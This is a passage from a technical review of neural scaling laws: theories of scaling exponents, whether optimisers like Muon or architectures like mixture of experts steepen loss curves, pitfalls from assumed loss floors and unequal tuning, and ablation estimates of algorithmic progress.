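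All three accounts suggest that the slope comes from the data, because the manifold's dimension and the frequencies of skills are, at least to a first approximation, properties of text. If a new architecture stored each skill in half as many parameters, it would match the old one with half the parameters at every size, so the gain wouldn't depend on scale. Sharma and Kaplan cite a similar comparison from Kaplan and colleagues, in which the losses of transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, differed by a constant factor over a wide range of sizes.

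The best evidence that text sets an exponent comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their argument starts from the fact that tokens further apart are less correlated. Let the correlation at distance n fall as n^(−u). Statistics gathered from D tokens contain random noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^(−u) equals D^(−1/2), which is n = D^(1/(2u)). Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token less uncertain, and this uncertainty falls towards the floor as n^(−v). Substituting the first result into the second gives

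loss above the floor ∝ D^(−v/(2u))

For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, u was 0.88 and v was 0.325, so the predicted q is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it is 0.141. Without any tuning of the theory to fit them, the learning curves of transformers trained on varying amounts of each text agreed with these values.

The test is not quite independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated v from the losses of trained models, since no one can count all long passages directly. Several architectures did give the same answer. The models in the study could also use only a few tens of preceding tokens, whereas current models use many thousands. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks shares these exponents and differs only in offset. Shallow networks and kernel methods, which use fixed features, fall outside this class and scale worse. An undiscovered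 class could scale better, since convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, already beat transformers on some artificial languages.

Power-law spectra or skill frequencies can't be the only cause of scaling laws. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 randomly linked points. This data contains no power laws, yet the loss followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. More complex data lowered the parameter exponent, from 0.98 for text generated from the statistics of token pairs to 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer.

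Barkeshli and colleagues also found a hint that training methods affect the parameter exponent. On natural text, the exponent was about 0.5 with maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with a network's width, and 0.35 with the standard rules. They call this result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also used different passage lengths and batch sizes.

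### Learning better features

Random-feature models leave out the main thing deep networks do, which is to change their internal features during training. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simple two-layer model with and without such changes. Let h measure how easy the task is for the network's initial features, so that with fixed features the loss falls with training time t as t^(−h). With feature learning it falls as

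t^(−2h/(1+h)) if h < 1, and still as t^(−h) if h > 1

At h = 0.5 the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks it nearly doubles. Most real datasets seem to fall on the hard side.

The network strengthens whichever features help with the task, and stronger features speed up later learning. On an easy task the strengthening levels off, so learning is faster by a constant factor and only the offset improves. On a hard task the features keep getting stronger throughout training, so the speed-up keeps growing and the slope changes.

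The slope with respect to compute also changes. If the spectrum falls as i^(−c), the slope on hard tasks goes from ch/(c+1) to 2ch/(c(1+h)+2). With c = 2 and h = 0.5, it rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and the compute-equivalent gain grows as the sixth root of compute, as it does when the slope rises from 0.05 to 0.06.

Deep networks fitted to curves of controlled difficulty closely followed the predicted exponents, as did networks trained on a million handwritten digits. On five million small colour images, the loss eventually fell faster than predicted. The model assumes squared error and the simplest kind of optimiser, which makes it quite different from language-model training. Current language models already learn features, so developers can't get this gain again.

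### Changing the optimiser

Most of this theory assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss for a small batch of examples. But as *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) points out, developers mostly train large language models with Adam and its variants, which choose a separate step size for each parameter.

*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that an optimiser can change the exponent in a random-feature model. The method uses momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. Developers normally keep the amount of momentum constant, but setting it according to the model's size gives a steeper curve than SGD does. Adam seems to have the same slope as SGD in that random-feature model, so a more sophisticated optimiser doesn't automatically scale better.

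Ramani and Jain (2026) measured exponents for five optimisers in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*. Their inputs are random 1,000-dimensional vectors whose i-th variance falls as i^(−(1+s)), so a larger s means a steeper spectrum. A fixed "teacher" network turns each input into a target value. The trained model has between 25 and 5,000 random ReLU features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. They tried six values of s and eight model sizes, repeated each combination ten times, and fitted exponents to the five largest sizes. They put natural language at an s of about 1.

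The optimisers differ in preconditioning, which means rescaling the adjustments so that the error shrinks faster in some directions. Without it, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction of variance λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. If the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−2) and the step size removes the error in the strongest direction in one step, then after 2,000 steps almost no error remains in the 10th direction, but 82% remains in the 100th. The full natural gradient divides the adjustment in each direction by its variance, so the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction. The matrix-sign method, a stand-in for the recent optimiser Muon, divides by the square root of the variance instead. The diagonal method, a stand-in for AdamW, the usual version of Adam, rescales each parameter separately.

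| Optimiser | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.185 | 0.118 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Sign of the gradient only | 0.228 | 0.181 | 0.141 | 0.079 | 0.041 | −0.007 |
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 0.275 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Matrix-sign | 0.351 | 0.362 | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.254 | 0.221 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.205 |

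At s = 1, the full natural gradient has an exponent of 0.314 ± 0.023, and gradient descent has 0.118 ± 0.066. The gap is small for flat spectra, where all directions learn at similar rates. The sign-only results are too noisy to give a reliable exponent at s = 0.75 or above.

However, the gap comes from unfinished training. In a linear regression, gradient descent and the natural gradient have the same best solution. The natural gradient result was computed by solving for that solution directly, while gradient descent had 2,000 steps at every model size. At s = 1 with 5,000 features, gradient descent's loss was still about 86% above the best possible. Over the 25-fold range of sizes in the fit, a difference of 0.196 in the exponent changes the loss by a factor of 1.9, so the shortfall is large enough to explain the whole difference. Ramani and Jain accept that part of the advantage depends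 on the limited number of steps, but argue that this case is relevant because real training is limited too. That is fair, but developers usually give larger models more steps, which would narrow the gap.

Ramani and Jain also think the change in slope may fade in large models, possibly to nothing, because large networks learn features that even out the spectrum without help from the optimiser. If better preconditioning steepened the curve for language models, its advantage should grow with model size, but they cite training runs in which the advantage of Muon and a similar optimiser over AdamW shrank from about 1.4x to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters.

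### When a new method should change the slope

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, offers a general condition. As in the skills account, a task consists of many components, and leaving out the j-th most valuable one adds a loss proportional to j^(−b). A learning system, meaning an architecture together with its training method, acquires them in some order of its own, which need not follow their value. With a budget of N components, let J be the number it has acquired from the top of the list before the first gap. If J grows as N^ρ, the exponent of the remaining loss lies between

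ρ(b − 1) and the smaller of b − 1 and ρb

With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent can range from 0.15 to 0.40. The lower end applies when the system has learned little beyond the first gap, and the upper end applies when it has skipped a few valuable components but learned many others.

If a new method learns little beyond the gap and doubles J at every budget, ρ stays the same and only the offset improves. To change the slope in this case, the method has to make J grow as a higher power of the budget. Gradient descent in Ramani and Jain's experiment shows the opposite extreme. As a rough rule, it learns a direction once ηλ times the number of steps exceeds 1. By that rule, 2,000 steps are enough for about 45 directions at s = 1, however many features the model has, so adding features brings little benefit.

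In Wang's framework, the method can also change the floor. Components that an architecture can never represent add a permanent loss to the one caused by the unpredictability of the text. If a new architecture removed some of that added loss, its compute-equivalent gain would eventually be undefined. Wang has not yet tested this mechanism. The results of his reanalysis of published training records depended on how he measured progress, and he proposes testing the mechanism first in a small system where researchers can observe every component.

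Measurements inside language models don't settle the matter either. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) widened the feed-forward layers of small transformers and measured how many directions the layers' activations effectively used. For rare tokens, this number grew as width to the power 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. But some models with very different internal geometry had matching losses, so a different exponent inside the network need not mean a different slope for the loss.

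Solvable models thus prove that a change of method can alter the slope, and they identify mechanisms to look for. They don't show how large the change would be in a language model, because they leave out attention, depth and usually feature learning, and their exponents are often several times those of real models. Small differences in slope also matter. If a method raised the slope from 0.050 to 0.052, its gain would grow by 1.3x for every thousandfold increase in compute, and no existing theory can predict a slope that precisely.

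### Errors caused by a wrong floor

Experiments have to measure the slope instead, and the result depends on the assumed floor. Let the true curve be L = E + a·C^(−α), and suppose an analyst subtracts a floor of E′ instead of E. The slope the analyst measures around a given loss L is

α′ = α·(L − E)/(L − E′)

A floor that is too low makes the curve look too flat, and one that is too high makes it look too steep. The error also depends on L, so it differs between two methods even when their true slopes are equal. Suppose the true floor is 1.70 and both methods have a slope of 0.15, but at the same compute the old method reaches a loss of 2.00 and the new one 1.94:

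| Assumed floor | Measured slope, old method | Measured slope, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| 1.60 | 0.113 | 0.106 |
| 1.70 (true) | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1.80 | 0.225 | 0.257 |

The new method's true compute gain is 4.4x at every scale. An analyst who assumed a floor of 1.80, well within the published range for web text, would conclude that the new method has a steeper curve. The analyst would then extrapolate from those slopes and expect the gain to grow by another factor of 2.4 if compute increased a thousandfold.

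Errors of this size occur in practice. Michaud and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor to the Pythia family of language models and found a parameter exponent of 0.083. Barkeshli and colleagues show that including a floor nearly doubles it. They also refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to data recovered from the original experiments. The refit gave a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a slope in compute of 0.178 instead of 0.154, a 16% difference in slope with no change of method. Comparisons of two methods are safer if they use the same text, fit a single floor to both curves and check whether the difference in slope persists with other plausible floors.

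The comparison of transformers with LSTMs has the same weakness, since Kaplan and colleagues didn't subtract a floor. If two loss curves differ by a constant factor before the subtraction, the lower one is steeper afterward. Transformers could therefore have a slightly better slope even though the curves look parallel.

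## Experiments on architectures and optimisers

Researchers can test whether a new method changes the slope by training models with the old and new methods at several scales and comparing the two curves. Two large studies did this, in 2017 and 2022, and found that better methods lowered the curve without making it steeper. Later work has found exceptions. Most are architectures that scale worse than the ordinary transformer, but a few changes seem to make the curve slightly steeper.

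### Evidence for parallel curves

Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time for their experiments. At each dataset size, they searched for the model size with the lowest error, then fitted a power law to the best results. Their exponents therefore describe how error falls with more data when the model size is tuned for each dataset size.

| Task | Methods | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
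| Predicting words | LSTMs with 2 or 4 layers; recurrent highway networks | 0.066 for all |
| Predicting characters | SGD; Adam | 0.094; 0.095 |
| Recognising speech | Deep Speech 2; an attention-based model | 0.299 for both |
| Translating German to English | LSTMs with attention | 0.128 |
| Classifying images | ResNets | 0.309 |

The scaling exponents were nearly the same for the methods compared. Adam's loss was about 5% lower than SGD's at every scale, so SGD needed about 1.7x as much data to match it.

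Equal exponents for data don't guarantee equal slopes in compute, however. The best model size grew as D^0.92 with Adam and as D^0.78 with SGD. If training takes the same number of passes over the data at every size, compute is proportional to N·D, so it grows as D^1.92 with Adam and D^1.78 with SGD. Dividing the data exponents by these powers gives slopes in compute of 0.050 for Adam and 0.053 for SGD, which makes Adam look slightly worse. This calculation is rough because Hestness and colleagues sought the most accurate model for each dataset, not the most compute-efficient one.

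Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, ran a similar test on translation from English to German, with up to 512 million pairs of sentences. They compared three architectures with about 300 million parameters each. One was a transformer with an encoder that reads the English and a decoder that writes the German. Another had only a decoder, as GPT models do, and the last combined a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder. They fitted

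L(D) = k·(1/D + c)^p

with D in millions of sentence pairs. The constant k sets the offset, and c makes the loss level off once a model of that size can't make use of more data. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three architectures well.

When data is scarce, c has little effect, and the amounts of data two architectures need to reach the same loss differ by the constant factor (k₁/k₂)^(1/p). By this formula, the LSTM hybrid needs 8% more data than the encoder-decoder, and the decoder-only model needs 25% less. But the decoder-only model's loss levels off sooner, and on the fitted curves the encoder-decoder overtakes it at about 9 million sentence pairs. The ranking of two models of fixed size can therefore change with the amount of data, even when they share an exponent.

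Bansal and colleagues assumed a shared exponent and checked that it fitted. This is a weaker test than estimating each exponent separately, because adjusting k and c can hide small differences between exponents. They found one change that clearly altered the exponent, which fell from 0.27 to 0.20 when a translation model had written the English half of each pair. Filtering the data or adding random errors to it changed only the other constants.

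### Architectures that scale differently

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) at Amazon trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of speech recordings to predict the next tenth of a second of sound. Both architectures' loss curves approached the same floor, but the slope in compute was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but with these slopes the transformer's gain grows as C^0.15, or about 1.4x for every tenfold increase in compute.

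They used one learning-rate schedule for all their models. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the best value depends on architecture and model size, so part of the difference in slope could come from tuning. They also give no margin of error for either slope. Still, the result is a counterexample to the claim that architecture never affects the slope, and the shared floor makes it stronger evidence than comparisons that leave the floor out.

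In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared far more designs. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, all for the same number of steps on the same web text. Several designs performed about as well as the ordinary transformer at small sizes but worse at larger ones. One was the lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a small filter that slides along the text. Its smallest version had a loss of 2.50, against 2.47 for a transformer with the same compute. Its largest version had a loss of 1.75, which a transformer reached with about a seventh of the compute. The transformer's compute advantage thus grew from about 1.1x to nearly 7x.

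Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to loss against the logarithm of compute for each architecture, and the ordinary transformer had the steepest slope. Its slope was 0.54, meaning that the loss fell by about 0.54 for each tenfold increase in compute. This slope is not the exponent of a power law, and it is biased against good architectures. If two power-law curves are parallel, the better model has less removable loss left at any given compute, so its loss falls by less per tenfold increase. A transformer with gated linear units, a change that many language models now include, had a slope of 0.49, which is too close to 0.54 to show that it scales worse.

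The bias can't explain the worst results. The Performer, a transformer that uses an approximation to attention that takes less compute, started with a higher loss than the ordinary transformer. If the two models' curves were parallel, its loss should have fallen further. But it fell by only 0.72 from the smallest size to the second largest, while the ordinary transformer's fell by 0.86 with about the same increase in compute. The Performer must have either a flatter curve or a loss floor that is higher because the model can't represent something in the text.

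Researchers have found it easy to make the slope worse, but these results are much weaker evidence about whether a new design can improve on the transformer's slope.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are the most widely used candidates. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores each expert for each token. The router sends the token to the highest-scoring experts, often one or two, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. With 32 experts and one chosen per token, the layer has 32 times as many feed-forward parameters as an ordinary layer but uses almost the same number of operations.

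Tay and colleagues included a model of this type, the Switch Transformer. They report a slope of 0.23 for it, less than half that of the ordinary transformer, but comparing the compute each design needed to reach the same loss gives a different result. The gains below come from interpolating between their results for ordinary transformers.

| Switch Transformer | Total parameters | Loss | Gain over ordinary transformer |
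|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 174 million | 2.01 | 1.2x |
| Small | 460 million | 1.85 | 1.6x |
| Base | 2.0 billion | 1.66 | 1.8x |
| Large | 3.9 billion | 1.56 | 1.9x |
| XL | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 0.7x |

The gain rises with scale until the last model, which did worse than the one before it. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled this model up badly and that it doesn't show what the design can do. Without that model, the results suggest that the benefit of experts grows with compute. But the increases are small at the largest scales, where an error of 0.01 in the loss would change the gain by 5–8%.

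Krajewski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Their scaling laws predict that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ones grows with the training budget, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026). Krajewski's team also found further gains from choosing the granularity well, that is, whether to use a few large experts or many small ones.

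*Coupled Scaling* (Shaowen Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further by passing each token through the middle layers of a mixture-of-experts model twice. It reports that this version had a steeper curve than one without the repetition, although the two had nearly the same number of parameters and operations per token. The largest benefits were in programming. But the two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention, so the steeper curve cannot be attributed to the repetition alone. The experiment used a company's private data and architecture, which makes it hard for outsiders to separate the causes.

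### How Adam and Muon work

An optimiser starts from the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It then moves the parameter by

learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

If one parameter's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 0.001, the ratio is 1 for both, so Adam moves them equally far. A parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign has an average gradient near zero, so it hardly moves. AdamW adds weight decay to this rule.

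Muon updates each matrix of weights as a whole. It averages recent gradients into one matrix, which can be written as a sum of patterns of change, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths roughly equal. If one pattern has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, both end up near 1, so the model also learns from weak patterns that the strong ones would otherwise outweigh. Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers usually still use Adam to train the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

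Jingyuan Liu and colleagues, who develop the Kimi models, brought Muon to large language models in 2025. As *MuonAll* (2025) recounts, they added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates for each matrix. They used this version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In controlled comparisons on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they reported that Muon was twice as efficient as AdamW at every size. *Muon* (2025), a smaller study of the optimiser, similarly found that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute.

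### Whether Muon's advantage lasts

Two careful studies since then have found a smaller gain, but their results differ on whether it holds for larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers. None was more than 1.4x as efficient as AdamW, and the gains shrank as models grew. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of about 1.4x for Muon at every model size tested.

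| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | at least 400,000 | about 120,000 |
| Settings for the largest models | predicted by a formula fitted to smaller ones | set by scaling rules |
| Muon's gain, smallest to largest | 1.4x to 1.1x | about 1.4x throughout |

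AdamW needs 1.4x as much compute as Muon, which people sometimes describe as a 40% gain. Switching to Muon saves about 29% of that compute.

The disagreement is mainly about hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Qiu and colleagues tuned these on their smallest model. For larger models, they changed the learning rate according to maximal update parameterisation and reduced weight decay in proportion to the network's width. When they kept both settings constant, Muon's gain quickly disappeared as models grew. When they scaled both the way that works for AdamW, the gain fell below 1.1x at 1.4 billion parameters, similar to the result of Wen and colleagues. They also tried doubling and halving the settings of their larger models, but this did not improve the results.

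Wen and colleagues searched more widely at small sizes, tuning every setting in turn. They concluded that only the learning rate needed to change with scale for Muon, so they didn't adjust its weight decay for the larger models. They checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search, but only for AdamW. Poor settings for the largest Muon models could therefore explain at least some of the decline. But the decline had already begun at sizes they tuned directly, where the gain fell from 1.4x to about 1.3x. Batch size also differed between the two studies. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports shrinking gains, and ranks two variants of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute that ranking largely to the small batches used in that study.

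The dispute concerns a very small difference in slope. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of model size, so it rose about 85-fold from Wen and colleagues' smallest model to their largest. A gain that falls from 1.4x to 1.1x over that range means Muon's slope is about 5% lower than AdamW's, while a constant gain of 1.4x would mean equal slopes. Extending their fitted curves, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Neither a falling gain nor a constant one supports the steeper curve that solvable models predict for better preconditioning.

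Muon seems to have a better slope than plain SGD. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a test with a language model of about 100 million parameters and up to 10 billion tokens, in which the loss above a fitted floor fell faster with data under Muon. This fits the theory but has little bearing on current practice, since developers who adopt Muon are usually replacing AdamW.

### How unequal tuning creates false gains

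Researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than the one they compare it with. Many studies of optimisers take their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that, for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to 2x as efficient. A new optimiser that was no better than AdamW, but had a well-chosen learning rate, would therefore appear to double efficiency, which is the gain reported for several published optimisers.

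Giving both optimisers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Comparing optimisers before training ends is also misleading, because their loss curves can cross several times as developers lower the learning rate towards the end.

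Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, re-tested a recent claim of this kind. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) had reported that Muon learns faster with scaled weight decay than with constant weight decay, and that larger models generally benefit more. It used the same weight-decay coefficient for both versions. Xin compared them on small mixture-of-experts models that use between 1.9 million and 15 million parameters per token. Scaled weight decay gave a gain of 1.52x with shared settings, but only 1.03x after Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version. The remaining advantage still grew with model size, so the original trend may be real even though tuning removed most of the gain.

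Poor tuning can also create a false change of slope. The best settings change as models grow, so settings chosen for a small model usually get worse with scale, possibly faster for one method than for the other. With a slope of 0.05, a loss that is 1% too high is equivalent to using 1.2x less compute. If Muon's true gain were 1.4x at every size, a 1% error in its largest model would reduce the measured gain there to 1.15x, and Muon would appear to scale worse.

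### Optimisers and internal representations

In May 2026, Jha and Reagen reported exponents that differ far more between optimisers, but these describe how activations spread out as the feed-forward layers widen, not how the loss falls. One of their measures of this spread, hard rank, is 1/Σp_i², where p_i is the share of the activations' variance in direction i. It equals 4 if four directions have a quarter of the variance each, and is close to 1 if a single direction has nearly all of it.

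Averaged over all tokens, hard rank grew as width to the power 0.29 with AdamW and 0.82 with Muon, so an eightfold increase in width multiplied hard rank by 1.8 with AdamW and 5.5 with Muon. The power law fit some of the AdamW results poorly. A second measure, which gives more weight to minor directions, differed much less between optimisers.

The closest work on loss itself assumes that the slopes are equal. Wang, Volkova and colleagues (2026) fixed the exponents at AdamW's values and fitted only a rescaling of resources for each optimiser, which made their extrapolations more stable. That stability is a good reason to use shared exponents for forecasts from limited data, but it doesn't prove that the exponents are the same.

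### Growing a model during training

In September 2026 Chen and colleagues published the most direct search for architectural changes that make the curve steeper. They suspected that deep transformers waste some of their layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and as this total grows, later layers change it proportionally less. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, so early in training a deep model may use compute on layers that only become useful later.

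They divided a transformer into an opening block of layers, a core and a closing block, and tested three changes. The boundary operator acts before each pass through the core and before the closing block. It replaces the running total h with

norm(h) + b·e

where norm(h) is the total rescaled to a standard size, e is the output of the opening block and b is a constant. Recursion sends each token through the core twice, using the same weights. Model growth starts with two passes and switches to four between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. In the version with separate weights, each pass has its own copy of the core, and growth duplicates the copies that have already been trained.

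Chen and colleagues trained each design with budgets of about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The table gives each design's gain over an ordinary transformer. The values for shared weights come partly from the ratios the paper reports between shared and separate weights.

| Design | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no other change | 1.08x | 1.08x |
| Boundary operator | 1.12x | 1.25x |
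| Boundary operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10x | 1.26x |
| Boundary operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.19x | 1.34x |
| The same with growth, shared weights | 1.12x | 1.36x |
| The same with growth, separate weights | 1.30x | 1.55x |

Recursion by itself added almost nothing to the boundary operator. Separate weights gave a roughly constant benefit, while the benefits of the boundary operator and growth increased with compute. These increases correspond to slopes only about 2% steeper for the boundary operator and 4% steeper for the operator with growth.

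Such small differences could easily come from tuning, so Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for every design, covering the learning rate and how to scale it, the number of tokens per parameter and the timing of growth. When they trained the model with the boundary operator using the ordinary transformer's settings, its improvement in slope vanished. Earlier researchers who reused a standard recipe could therefore have missed the effect.

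If the boundary operator works by making deep layers useful, as they propose, its benefit should grow only when models get deeper. A further test supports this explanation, because the operator's gain stayed constant when they made models larger only by widening them.

Chen and colleagues then trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the largest budget in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate from the fitted curves a gain of 1.8x at this scale, and they project 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP. The 1.8x relies on an extrapolated curve for the ordinary transformer, whose actual loss might also have been lower than predicted. The 2.7x requires extrapolating over another factor of 8,000 in compute.

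The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched the benchmark score of GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version with about a nineteenth of the compute. If growth and the boundary operator account for 1.8x of this, the remaining factor of about 10 comes from other changes, such as better data and Muon. The GPT-3 score is also an estimate from a different evaluation, so this comparison is weak evidence about the slope.

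Recursion was more useful when data was scarce. With 100 million tokens repeated ten times, the best number of passes through the core rose from about one at the smallest budget to seven at the largest. Adding passes took 2.2x less compute than enlarging the model to reach the same loss, even after Chen and colleagues had tuned weight decay for the larger models. They suggest that overfitting depends on the number of parameters a model stores, which extra passes don't increase. Recursion could therefore become more valuable as developers run out of new text, even though it doesn't change the slope when text is plentiful.

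### What a convincing test needs

A slope that is 4% steeper multiplies the gain by only 1.2 when compute grows a hundredfold, and by 1.4 when it grows ten-thousandfold. To detect the steeper slope over the shorter range, an experimenter has to measure the gain at each end to within a few percent. A wider range makes the difference easier to detect, but the largest models become more expensive to tune and to train more than once.

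Repeated runs are needed because the random starting weights and the order of the data affect the final loss. If that loss is off by a small amount δ, the error in the gain is roughly

δ / (α·(L − E))

With a slope of 0.154, an error of 0.003 changes the gain by about 2% when the loss is 1.0 above the floor, and by 8% when it is 0.25 above, as it is for Chinchilla. Noise therefore matters most for large models, which are also the most expensive to train repeatedly. Pairing the runs helps, because two methods that share a random seed also share some of the same random variation. Xin did this with four pairs at the smallest size, and scaled weight decay did better in all four. A test of slope also needs similar pairs at the largest size.

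Each method also needs its own settings at every scale, and evidence that nearby settings are no better. These settings include the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. Chen and colleagues found that it was 5 for the ordinary transformer and 7 or 8 for grown models. Using the same ratio for every method would favour whichever method it suited best.

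Researchers can compare the compute that two methods need to reach the same loss without knowing the loss floor. If this horizontal distance between the curves widens steadily over the measured range, the gain is growing. The floor matters when researchers fit exponents and extrapolate beyond the data. They could remove the uncertainty about it by using artificial text whose unpredictability they can calculate exactly, but the results might not carry over to real text.

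The best way to check an extrapolation is to predict the losses of larger models for both the old method and the new one, and then train those models. Chen and colleagues did this only for the grown model. Training an ordinary transformer with the same 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and a few more with slightly larger budgets, would replace their estimated gain of 1.8x with a measured one.

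## An experimental reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023

Small differences in slope add up as compute grows, and the compute used to train leading language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude in roughly a decade. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from a statistical analysis of published models that algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that progress one innovation at a time.

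Their own experiments on small models explained 7.9x of this. Published estimates add 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The product of all four factors is 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes or swaps one component of a system to measure what it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that threshold because every version could reach it. At this very high loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5%.

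| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising activations before each block | Normalising after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Cosine decay of the learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

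Normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and a position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. None of these gains reaches 2x. The SGD figure also depends on a small batch and very high momentum, settings that researchers worked out only recently. SGD did very badly with batches above 128.

To see how the gains combine, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the gains from each change alone predicts a 3.55x difference between the modern and retro versions, but the measured difference was 1.33x. Between the modern transformer and an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They attribute the gap to how well components suit one another. An old part in an otherwise modern model may do more harm than it did in the old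 model, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

The size of this effect is uncertain, because the combined gains come from smooth curves fitted to many runs. Measured from individual training curves instead, the modern transformer's gain is 2.7x over the retro version and 5.9x over the LSTM. The gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer is then 5.9/2.7, or 2.2x, and multiplying this by 3.55 gives a predicted total of 7.8x. Multiplying the single gains therefore overstates the total by a factor of 1.3 with individual curves and 2.7 with fitted curves. Multiplying a long list of published gains is likely to give too high a total, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much.

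### An earlier search for scale dependence

The missing factor of 290 could come from innovations whose gains grow with compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already divided innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. From published results, they put the transformer's gain at 20–50x and that of mixture of experts at 7–11x, and classed both as compute-dependent. The 50x figure comes from comparing a single model with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Training a group multiplies the compute required, so 50x is probably too high.

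They then trained small GPT-type models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each:

| Change to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |

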